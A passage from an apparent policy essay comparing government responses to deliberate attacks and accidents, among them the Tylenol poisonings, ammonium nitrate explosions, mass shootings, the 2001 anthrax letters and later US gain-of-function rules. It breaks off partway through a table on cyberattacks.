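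The poisoner apparently filled some Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules with cyanide, put a few in each of eight containers and returned the containers to the front of shop displays, according to Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*. The packaging met every federal requirement of the time but had no seal to show if someone had opened it. The first victims died on 29 September.

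Suspicion of the manufacturer soon passed. On the second day, Johnson & Johnson learned that poisoned capsules had come from factories in both Pennsylvania and Texas (Moore, 1982, *The fight to save Tylenol*). It was very unlikely that anyone had poisoned the product at both, so the tampering must have happened around Chicago.

The company's chairman, James Burke, wanted to recall all Extra-Strength capsules. The FBI advised against it because a recall would show the poisoner that he could force a major corporation to give in, and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. The FDA changed its position on 5 October, after what looked like a copycat poisoning with strychnine in California. Johnson & Johnson then recalled 31 million bottles worth over $100 million at retail. Other copycats put rat poison and hydrochloric acid in pills, and parents reported pins in Halloween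 sweets, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Local governments acted first. Cook County, which includes Chicago, passed an ordinance in early October requiring sealed containers, and the city proposed a similar one. Manufacturers faced differing local rules and, according to HeinOnline, asked for federal action. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982), the FDA announced a national rule on 5 November, 37 days after the first deaths, with the industry's backing. Capsules and liquids had to comply by February 1983, tablets by May 1983, and everything on sale by February 1984.

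In October 1983 Congress passed the Federal Anti-Tampering Act, which made it a federal crime to tamper with consumer products. The Department of Justice's *Tampering With Consumer Products* describes the act as a response to the Tylenol deaths. Unlike the packaging rule, which controlled what the attacker had used, the act was aimed at future attackers. Stella Nickell, the first person convicted under it, poisoned Excedrin capsules in 1986, killing her husband and a stranger. She hoped to make her husband's death look like random tampering and collect more insurance money.

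Tylenol recovered quickly. Its share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 7% after the poisonings but was back at 34% in 1985, according to Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow*. Johnson & Johnson had spent an estimated $300 million on the recall and on promoting its new triple-sealed packages, which it unveiled six days after the federal rule, as Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) reports.

Capsules remained vulnerable to tampering. In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and the manufacturer stopped making any non-prescription medicine in capsule form. The Press' *Pain-killer sales stopped* (1986) reports that the company promoted "caplets" instead, which are solid, capsule-shaped pills.

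Regulators were slower to tighten the rules for other brands. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) reports three deaths from poisoned capsules in 1986. In 1989 the agency required two protective features on most packages of hard capsules. Two more people died in 1991 after taking poisoned capsules from Sudafed packages that met this standard. The cut foil and wrong-sized capsules were obvious signs of tampering, but the victims did not notice or understand them. The agency proposed sealing the capsules themselves and made this compulsory in 1998 (Federal Register, 1998). The 1982 rule led to sixteen years of further regulation, but three sets of deaths drove the changes, so they do not show how long concern about the original attack lasted.

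### Why the response fell on the package

The killer was still at large when the FDA wrote its rule, and a seal offered some protection whoever he was. But an arrest might not have prevented the rule, because copycats had already shown that others could do the same. The agency also strengthened its requirements in 1989, after Nickell's conviction.

Seals were cheap and familiar. Companies had used them since the early 1900s, mostly to deter theft and stop customers from sampling products. The FDA estimated that 10% to 30% of the two billion packages affected each year already had some protection, and that protecting the rest would add one or two cents per package, or $20 million to $40 million a year. Hamm's survey suggests that manufacturers did not bear this cost, since prices rose by considerably more.

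Tylenol's maker also had a strong commercial reason to want seals. In company surveys that Moore cites, 87% of Tylenol users accepted that the manufacturer was not responsible, but 61% of respondents still said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules again. Half said the same of Tylenol tablets, which nobody had poisoned. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company, told Retro Report that people had lost trust in the packaging rather than the medicine, and a new package could address that directly.

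After the 1991 deaths, the FDA considered banning hard capsules or keeping them behind the pharmacy counter. Manufacturers had accepted better packaging, but they opposed both of these measures, which threatened a profitable product. The agency decided against a ban, arguing that many people find capsules easier to swallow, that some drugs cannot be made into tablets, and that a ban might give people a false sense of security about other products.

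Hamm compares the seals with child-resistant caps, which protect against accidents. In the early 1960s, American officials began trying to reduce accidental poisonings of children, first through public information, but Congress did not pass a packaging law until 1970. That law required tests showing that the caps worked, while the 1982 rule did not require such tests for seals. The 1982 rule therefore came faster partly because its standard was less demanding.

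### Overdoses of the same drug

Acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, can destroy the liver in large doses. Britons know it as paracetamol. In 1977, five years before the poisonings, an expert panel told the FDA that a warning about severe liver damage was "obligatory". ProPublica's *Use Only as Directed* describes what happened next:

- **1977:** Tylenol's maker, McNeil, opposed the warning, arguing that it would frighten customers and help competing brands.
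- **1988:** The FDA tentatively chose a general overdose warning that did not mention the liver, partly to avoid telling suicidal people what an overdose could do.
- **1998:** It required a warning for people who drank heavily. McNeil had already added one.
- **2009:** It required all non-prescription products to warn of severe liver damage, in the FDA's *Organ-Specific Warnings* (2009).
- **2011:** It limited prescription pills to 325 milligrams of acetaminophen each, but still allowed up to 650 milligrams in pills sold without a prescription.

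The liver warning took 32 years. Between 2001 and 2010, 1,567 Americans died after accidentally taking too much acetaminophen, about 150 a year and more than twenty times the toll of the Tylenol poisonings every year. Higher estimates usually include suicides. Harvard Health's *Acetaminophen Overdose*, for example, gives 458 deaths a year from acute liver failure after deliberate and accidental overdoses combined. Estimates of hospital admissions vary even more, from 2,600 a year in an article by Harden (2025) to 38,000 in one by Sawani, in *Did FDA regulation reduce high rates of opioid-acetaminophen overdoses?*

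Stricter limits seem to help. Sawani describes a study in which hospital admissions linked to the prescription pills had been rising before 2011, then fell by 13% annually after the limit. Admissions linked to non-prescription products, which the limit did not cover, kept rising. In 1998 Britain limited how many tablets customers could buy at once, mainly to prevent suicides. A later study estimated that deaths linked to the drug fell by 43%, with 765 fewer suicides over 11 years.

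Seals restored confidence in Tylenol, whereas a liver warning threatened it. That difference is more important than the price of the remedy, which cannot explain the delay because printing a warning costs almost nothing. Pack limits threatened sales directly, and British sales of the drug fell by 60% in the first two years. In 2009 an American panel narrowly voted against limiting pack sizes, and some members worried that arthritis patients would have to make repeated trips to the shop.

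Intent may have contributed to the contrast, but overdoses also differ from the poisonings in how they happen. They kill people one at a time across the country, often after days of flu-like symptoms, so they never become a focusing event. Some people also blame the victims for taking too much.

A sudden cluster of accidental deaths is a fairer comparison. In the autumn of 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid and not tested for safety. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The bill had been under discussion for five years, and the deaths helped get it passed. The law changed the drug industry far more than the Tylenol rule did, although the deaths were accidental.

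### Ammonium nitrate

Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that can explode. It has killed people in both attacks and accidents, which makes it possible to compare responses to the same material.

| Event | What happened | Deaths | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 1947 | Fire on a cargo ship | About 580 | Lawsuits against the federal government, then compensation |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 | Prosecution of the bombers and a wider anti-terrorism law |
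| Toulouse, France, 2001 | Explosion at a fertiliser factory | 31 | Stricter French and European safety rules |
| West, Texas, 2013 | Fire at a fertiliser depot, cause disputed | 15 | Stronger chemical safety rules, later weakened |
| Beirut, 2020 | Fire in a port warehouse | More than 200 | Resignation of the government |

Police had Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, in custody within hours of the attack. The anti-terrorism law that Congress passed a year later restricted prisoners' appeals and made it easier to deport suspected terrorists. It ordered a study of chemicals that bombers might use but did not restrict them.

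Congress did not require controls on sales of ammonium nitrate until 2007, and the law is still in the United States Code (*Secure Handling of Ammonium Nitrate*, 2024). The Department of Homeland Security's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* describes a plan to register buyers and sellers and screen each applicant. CISA, the agency now responsible for the plan, reports in *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations* that officials asked for comments in 2008 and again in 2011, then released a technical assessment in 2019. In September 2025, thirty years after the bombing, the Department of Homeland Security's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still listed the plan under "long-term actions", a category for rules that agencies do not expect to advance within a year.

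The European Union went further with a 2013 regulation that restricted public access to several chemicals bombers had used. A stricter one, in force since February 2021, bars the general public from buying stronger forms of ammonium nitrate and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Farmers, who most need ammonium nitrate as a fertiliser, can still buy it, and gardeners can use something else. But an attacker could get around the ban by setting up a farm business. Anders Behring Breivik, who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011, bought fertiliser through one he had set up.

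After the accidents, people mostly asked who had stored the material so carelessly. The victims of Texas City sued the US government, which had produced the fertiliser for foreign aid. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1953, but Congress voted to compensate them two years later. In Beirut, about 2,750 tonnes had lain in the port for more than six years despite repeated warnings to officials. Protesters blamed the state, and the cabinet resigned within a week. The Toulouse explosion came ten days after September 11, and some people suspected terrorism, but French courts eventually convicted the factory's operator and its former manager. The European Union responded by extending its safety rules to more sites that held ammonium nitrate.

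Attacks with ammonium nitrate raised the question of who should be allowed to buy it, while accidents raised the question of how to store it. Either question can lead to controls on the chemical, but farmers and dealers tend to resist limits on sales, while storage rules mainly affect companies that hold large amounts.

The explosion at West shows how a finding of intent can divert attention from storage. The blast injured more than 260 people and wrecked 142 houses, a nursing home and two schools, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A month later, officials called the cause undetermined and could not rule out arson, The Texas Tribune's *Cause of Explosion in West Ruled Undetermined* (2013) reported. In May 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) declared the fire a criminal act. It named no suspect and offered a reward of up to $50,000, according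 to Chemistry World's *Fire that caused West Fertilizer explosion was a ‘criminal act’*.

The arson finding remains in dispute, partly because the ATF reached it by eliminating other explanations. ABC13's *8 years after West fertilizer plant explosion, case remains unsolved* reported that the case was still unsolved five years after that finding. Whatever started the fire, the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that workers had stored the fertiliser near combustible material. It also criticised planning decisions that had let homes and schools be built around the depot, and the lack of safety inspections.

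The explosion had led the Obama administration to review its chemical safety rules. Jordan Barab, who led the review at the workplace safety agency, told Texas Public Radio (2021) that the ATF gave neither his agency nor the White House any warning of its announcement. The Environmental Protection Agency still strengthened its rules in January 2017, but the Trump administration weakened them in 2019. Barab said the main justification for weakening them was that the earlier rules had ignored the arson finding. He objected that a fire should not have led to an explosion, whoever had started it. He had worked on the stronger rules, so his account comes from one side of the dispute. Neither version of the rules added ammonium nitrate to the list of chemicals they covered.

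### Firearms after massacres

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, Australia. Twelve days later the federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. The government raised taxes temporarily to buy back about 650,000 guns. The prime minister, John Howard, had just won a large majority, and gun owners had no constitutional right they could use to challenge the ban.

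In 1996 a man killed sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, and the next year Britain banned almost all private handguns. Fewer than 60,000 people held certificates for handguns. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Less than four weeks later, parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic firearms.

The usual outcome in the United States has been very different. In December 2012, a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend them won only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Congress passed a modest law in 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 and gave states money for other measures, but did not ban any type of gun.

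All these killings were deliberate, so intent cannot explain this difference. The United States has more guns than people, a constitutional right to bear arms and a well-organised gun lobby that can use the Senate's rules to block a popular bill. Many owners also see their guns as protection against such attackers, so a massacre can make them want a gun more.

Even in the United States, a government may control a weapon if few people would miss it. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people that night using bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Most gun owners had no use for bump stocks, one small company dominated the market, and even the National Rifle Association called for more regulation of them. The Trump administration banned them in December 2018. The Supreme Court overturned the ban in 2024, ruling that the ATF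 had exceeded its powers. A law passed by Congress would have avoided this problem, but Congress had not passed one.

### Liquids in aircraft cabins and lorries in crowds

On 10 August 2006 British police announced that they had broken up a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners with explosives disguised as soft drinks. The same day the United States banned nearly all liquids from aircraft cabins, and Britain banned almost all hand luggage. Within three months both had settled on allowing liquids in containers of up to about 100 millilitres. The plot had killed nobody and the main suspects were in custody, but it had high signal value because it revealed a method that airport checks would probably have missed.

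The restriction has lasted far longer than the alarm. It affects nearly every air passenger, but the inconvenience to each is small, and they can buy a drink after security. Nearly two decades after the plot, airports have begun to relax the limit, but only as they install scanners that can check larger containers. This is unusually good evidence that a safeguard can persist after a single event, because the limit stayed in place through long periods without a similar plot.

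In July 2016 a man drove a hired lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. Similar attacks followed in Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York. Cities responded mainly with bollards, concrete blocks and road closures. Britain introduced a voluntary security scheme for vehicle hire companies, but no country made it substantially harder for ordinary people to hire or drive a van.

Vehicles are hard to restrict because an attacker needs only an ordinary one, and millions of people drive for work. Barriers can protect a market or a parade without affecting deliveries elsewhere. They also shift responsibility to whoever manages the street. After a driver killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, much of the criticism concerned the city's street barriers, which workers were still replacing.

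One control meant to prevent lorry accidents also helped during an attack. The European Union had required automatic emergency braking on new lorries, and German media reported that this system stopped the lorry that a terrorist drove into a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016. Twelve people died that night, but the lorry might have gone much further without the braking system.

### Conditions for controlling the instrument

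After an attack, a government can pursue the attacker, protect likely targets or restrict what the attacker used. It is more likely to impose restrictions when punishing the attacker does not satisfy the public and few people have strong reasons to oppose them. The Tylenol case suggests four conditions that favor restrictions: a cheap fix or substitute exists, few legitimate users would lose much, the industry is weak or willing to accept controls, and the attacker is unknown or still at large.

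| Attack or plot | Cheap fix or substitute | Few users lose much | Weak or willing industry | Attacker out of reach | Control on the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol, 1982 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Port Arthur, 1996 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Airliner plot, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, until 2024 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Law, but no final rule |
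| Nice, 2016 | No | No | No | No | No |

These entries are rough judgements about six well-known cases, and it is easy to choose conditions that fit when the outcomes are already known. The Tylenol case also cannot be used to test conditions that were partly drawn from it. Cases that do not fit the pattern are more informative.

Low cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety measure to be adopted quickly. The liver warning on acetaminophen was about as cheap as a safety measure can be, but it took 32 years to adopt. Australia's gun buyback went ahead within months even though it needed a tax increase. Who pays seems to matter more than the amount, since taxpayers shared the cost of the buyback and gun owners received compensation.

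The limit on liquids shows that a control can affect almost everyone and still last. Hundreds of millions of passengers lost a small convenience, but no organised group lost its livelihood or something its members considered a right. The number of users therefore matters less than how much each would lose and how well they can organise. American gun owners are numerous and organised. Many British handgun owners cared strongly about their sport, but they were too few to prevent a ban.

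A control can also lapse despite industry support. A federal programme for securing dangerous chemical sites, which included checking workers for links to terrorism, expired in July 2023. According to *CFATS Legislative Update*, from the fertiliser industry's trade association, TFI, Senator Rand Paul blocked the programme's renewal almost alone, and neither the Senate leadership nor the Biden administration made renewal a priority. TFI later joined other business groups in asking the incoming Trump administration to revive it. No recent attack had put chemical sites in the news, so there was little public demand for renewal.

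The evidence is weakest for the idea that governments impose controls only when the attacker is out of reach. Police had arrested the Port Arthur gunman, the Christchurch gunman and the main suspects in the airliner plot before governments restricted what they had used or planned to use. An unknown attacker may still add to the pressure for controls, as in the Tylenol case and after the anthrax letters of 2001, when Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens before investigators had identified the sender. But the supposed arsonist at West was also unknown, and the supposed arson became an argument for weaker safety rules.

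## The 2001 anthrax letters and the oversight of biological research

Congress tightened controls on dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the controls kept growing for 25 years. In July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ended federal funding for some experiments. But many of the later rules followed other events, including accidents.

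### The letters and the investigation

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. The spores infected at least 22 people and killed five, according to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, and one sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

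The letters seemed to come from Islamist terrorists. The four letters that investigators recovered all carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". At first investigators did not know whether to look for a foreign state, a terrorist organisation, a domestic group or one person. By November 2001 the FBI was publicly describing the likely sender as a loner in the United States with laboratory skills.

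The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland. Nobody has recorded a natural outbreak of the strain since, so whoever sent the letters almost certainly used spores from a laboratory culture.

Public suspicion first fell on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the institute. The FBI later cleared him, and the government paid him millions of dollars in a settlement. Meanwhile, investigators had found four unusual genetic variants in the letters' spores and looked for them in samples from laboratories that held the Ames strain. Eight of the 947 samples that gave clear results contained all four variants. The FBI traced all eight to a single flask that Bruce Ivins, a scientist working on anthrax vaccines, kept at the institute. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.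 In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

The Justice Department's summary describes the link to the flask as conclusive. But a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI’s Investigation* (2011). The same variants might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had relied on laboratories to submit their own samples. The case against Ivins also rested on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory before each mailing, but it never went to trial.

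### Limits on who may hold dangerous agents

Before the attack, American law controlled the shipment of dangerous pathogens but barely restricted who could possess them. In 1995 a man with links to white supremacists obtained plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. An anti-terrorism law passed after the Oklahoma City bombing then required laboratories to register before sending or receiving anything on a list of "select agents". A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to register.

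The Patriot Act closed part of this gap in October 2001, three weeks after the first death. It banned possession of select agents by several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. The act also made it a crime to hold any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify.

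The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 turned these limits into a permanent system of supervision. A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must:

- register with the federal health or agriculture department
- submit the names of everyone who will have access, so that the FBI can check them
- control access to the agents and keep an inventory of them
- report any theft, loss or release
- accept federal inspections.

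These rules are the clearest institutional result of the attack. They have lasted more than two decades without another such attack in the United States, and the 2026 policy leaves them in force.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, however, the 2002 rules would probably not have stopped him. He had access to the spores because of his job, and the FBI's check mainly searches official records for reasons to disqualify someone. The government did more about insiders only after the FBI had named him. Following a 2010 executive order, new rules in 2012 required laboratories with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, to assess whether staff were suitable before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards. The attribution therefore widened the government's focus, which had been mainly on outsiders and unregistered laboratories, to include trusted scientists.

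### From people to experiments

Checking who holds a pathogen does not limit what authorised scientists do with it. In early 2001, months before the letters, Australian researchers reported that inserting a single gene into the mousepox virus allowed it to kill vaccinated mice. In 2002 another team reported building live poliovirus using DNA ordered by post. Both are dual-use research, legitimate work whose results somebody could also use to cause harm.

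A National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink considered this problem in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report. The committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" and recommended that expert committees review them before they began. Laboratories did not have to follow this advice, but the list has remained influential, and the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are similar to it.

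| Fink report, 2004 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine |
| Creating resistance to useful drugs | Creating resistance to treatment or prevention, or helping an agent evade detection |
| Helping an agent evade detection | Included in the category above |
| Making an agent more virulent | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences |
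| Making an agent more transmissible | Increasing stability, transmissibility or ability to spread |
| Changing which species an agent infects | Changing which species or tissues an agent infects |
| Making an agent usable as a weapon | No separate category |
| Not listed | Making a population more susceptible |
| Not listed | Recreating an extinct or eradicated agent |

The virologist Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the 2026 categories appeared in the Fink report, which he calls excellent but neglected.

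The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 on the committee's advice. The board could only make recommendations. In 2007 it revised Fink's list and proposed that scientists and their institutions screen research for dual-use risks. The government did not adopt a general policy for another five years.

Two experiments on bird flu ended the delay. In 2011 teams under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. In December 2011 the NSABB recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The following March, after the teams had revised their papers, it recommended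 publishing both in full, though six members still opposed this for Fouchier's.

That same week the government issued its first policy on dual-use research. It required federal agencies to check the projects they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins, and to agree on plans to reduce any risks they found. A companion policy, issued in September 2014 and effective a year later, required universities and other institutions to review such research themselves.

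The H5N1 experiments were neither an attack nor an accident, and they harmed nobody, but critics worried that a terrorist might copy the method or that the altered virus might escape. The experiments led to a rule that the anthrax attack had not produced in ten years, although officials already had a draft to build on from the NSABB's earlier work.

### The laboratory accidents of 2014

In June 2014 staff at a bioterrorism laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax to colleagues, believing they had killed it. Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live bacteria, though none fell ill. In July, workers clearing a government storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory.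 The agency closed two laboratories and temporarily stopped shipments from its high-containment facilities.

That October the White House cited these incidents when it paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The government also asked researchers to halt existing work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions.

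Staff had failed to kill bacteria, lost track of old vials and contaminated a sample, but none of these accidents had involved that kind of experiment. Still, if the country's leading public health agency could make such mistakes, people had reason to doubt whether any laboratory could safely handle a virus that might start a pandemic. The reaction fits Burns and colleagues' finding that perceived incompetence influences public response more than casualties do.

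The accidents also helped people who already opposed the research, much as Bhopal helped campaigners for the right to know. In July 2014 a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch cited the recent accidents when they called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens. Several had already criticised the H5N1 experiments. Without the controversy over those experiments, the government might have responded to the accidents only with better procedures for killing anthrax and tracking vials.

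The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals before deciding whether to fund them. An expert panel in the department had to review any project likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next five years, partly because the framework's definition of these pathogens was narrow.

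### Covid-19 and the funding ban

The Covid-19 pandemic made gain-of-function research a national political issue. Nobody has established whether the virus spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where scientists had studied coronaviruses with some American funding. The possibility of an accident increased pressure for stricter rules.

In 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that merged the earlier ones and covered many more agents. Institutions had to assess relevant research before it began, and the funding agency had to further review proposals involving the most dangerous pathogens. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement within 120 days and directing agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

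The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, announced its first measures in its *Implementation Update* (2025), two days after the order. According to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*, NIH said in June 2025 that it would end support for such work by foreign institutions in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support everywhere else.

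The replacement policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if serious harm to society could follow. The ban includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of agents, but this one can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

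Scientists who apply for federal money must now state in writing whether their work falls under the definition. If it might, they and a committee at their institution must weigh its risks and benefits, and a new federal review body must advise that the project is not in the banned category. If a funded project later appears to be in the banned category, the scientists must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

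The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The U.S. Government will instead convene a group of agencies to follow developments that involve both biology and AI. The ban also does not cover privately funded laboratories, although the policy calls for officials to consider further rules for them.

Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban, which he thinks covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban's categories are so broad that it will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. One of the society's officials argued for spending more on safe facilities and training instead. The dispute is partly about what counts as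 dangerous, because scientists often need to learn how a pathogen evades a drug or vaccine to design a better one.

Much of the new system was still unfinished in late 2026. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. According to a Harvard Medical School list of policy changes, which includes notices up to 16 November, research already identified as potentially dangerous remained on hold until NIH set its own requirements. NIH had told the institutions it funds that, from July 2027, they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow federal screening rules, which are meant to prevent people from ordering the genes of a dangerous pathogen.

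### What the attack changed

Each of these measures had more than one cause. The following table gives the event that seems to have mattered most for each, judging by its timing and the reasons officials gave.

| Measure | Main trigger | What it mainly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act limits, 2001 | September 11 and the anthrax letters | Who may hold agents |
| Select agent rules, 2002 | The same attacks | Laboratories and staff with access |
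| Fink report and NSABB, 2004 | The attacks and published experiments | Advice on experiments |
| Staff suitability checks, 2012 | The FBI's conclusion about Ivins | Trusted insiders |
| Dual-use policy, 2012 | The H5N1 experiments | Experiments on 15 agents |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Laboratory accidents, after the H5N1 dispute | Experiments on three kinds of virus |
| Framework of 2017 | The need to replace the pause | Enhanced pandemic pathogens |
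| Policies of 2024 and 2026 | Covid-19 and the suspicion of an accident | Experiments on a growing range of agents |

The anthrax attack mainly raised concern about people with access to pathogens. Binding rules on the research itself came only later, after the H5N1 experiments, the 2014 accidents and the pandemic. The accidents did more than the attack to stop particular experiments, but the H5N1 dispute also contributed, and it is hard to say how much effect either would have had alone.

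The attack still contributed greatly to the later rules. It gave the Fink committee's work urgency and led the government to create a board that could assess the H5N1 papers. However, concern about research did not depend on an attack. NIH issued its first safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, after scientists themselves raised the alarm and before any known disaster. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing those guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards, not only engineered ones.

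Attacks and accidents also call for different precautions. Biosecurity aims to prevent theft and deliberate misuse, while biosafety aims to prevent accidental infection or release. A background check does little to prevent mistakes by a careful, honest scientist. Either danger can justify a ban on creating a pathogen, which may be why limits on experiments have attracted support from people who disagree about which is greater.

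### More biodefence and more people with access

The attack led to stricter controls, but it also increased the number of people working with dangerous pathogens. NIH spending on biodefence research rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion by 2004. Total civilian biodefence spending, which also paid for vaccines, drugs and help for local health services, grew from well under $1 billion a year to more than $5 billion.

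The money paid for new laboratories. Between 2004 and 2008 the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 to 1,362. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress reported that nearly 15,000 people at about 400 facilities had permission to handle select agents. The exact increase since 2001 is unknown because laboratories did not have to register possession of select agents at that time.

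Critics argued that this growth made another attack or accident more likely. If N people have access to an agent and each has a small yearly chance p of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is about N × p. With 15,000 people and an invented p of one in a million, the yearly chance is about 1.5%. Doubling the number of people doubles this risk unless better checks halve p. More staff and experiments also create more opportunities for accidents.

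This criticism is harder to dismiss because, in the FBI's view, the sender was a biodefence scientist rather than an outsider. In its summary, the Justice Department suggests that Ivins acted because his life's work seemed destined to fail without "an unexpected event". If so, the attack produced the interest in biodefence that he wanted, and the government responded by giving more scientists access to similar material.

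Several events supported the concern about accidents. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while working on a biodefence project. The university did not report the infection for a year, and the CDC suspended the university's work on select agents. In 2009 congressional auditors found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories or deciding how many the country needed. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade, believing it was dead.

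In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists also complained about research priorities in an open letter to the director of NIH, Elias Zerhouni. They calculated that grants for research on six bacteria considered likely weapons had risen from 33 in the five years before 2001 to 497 in the following four, while grants for many of the more common bacteria had fallen. Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious disease institute, replied that most of the biodefence money was additional and would also help against natural diseases.

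Defenders of biodefence accept that more access brings some risk but argue that the research reduces the harm from an outbreak. By the late 2000s the United States had enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Biodefence agencies helped pay for the first approved Ebola vaccine. Scientists at the institute where Ivins had worked helped show that the drug remdesivir protected monkeys against Ebola, and doctors later used it to treat Covid-19. New buildings and stricter supervision may also have made each laboratory safer than those of the 1990s.

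These benefits are real, but the country may not have needed so many laboratories to achieve them. Vaccine development may require a few well-run centres rather than hundreds. No one has measured p, which could be far lower than one in a million, or far higher for a few troubled people. The number of organisations registered to hold select agents has since fallen below 250, reversing part of the expansion, but the rules that came with it remain.

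## Who was blamed after four major cyberattacks

After the anthrax letters, Congress put the laboratories that held dangerous pathogens under closer supervision. The people responsible for security matter at least as much in cyberattacks, because the attacker usually gets in through software that somebody failed to repair or protect. Four attacks between 2017 and 2021 are the closest precedent for attacks that involve AI, such as the 2026 break-in at the software platform Hugging Face, which also happened over computer networks.

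| Attack | Harm | Whom the US government named, and when | Custodians blamed | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers locked | North Korea, after seven months | The US National Security Agency (NSA), British health authorities | More money and monitoring for hospital security |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Billions of dollars in damage | Russia's military, after nearly eight months | A Ukrainian software company | Narrower insurance cover |
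| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | Spying on nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Russia's foreign intelligence service, after four months | SolarWinds and its security chief | Security standards for federal software suppliers |
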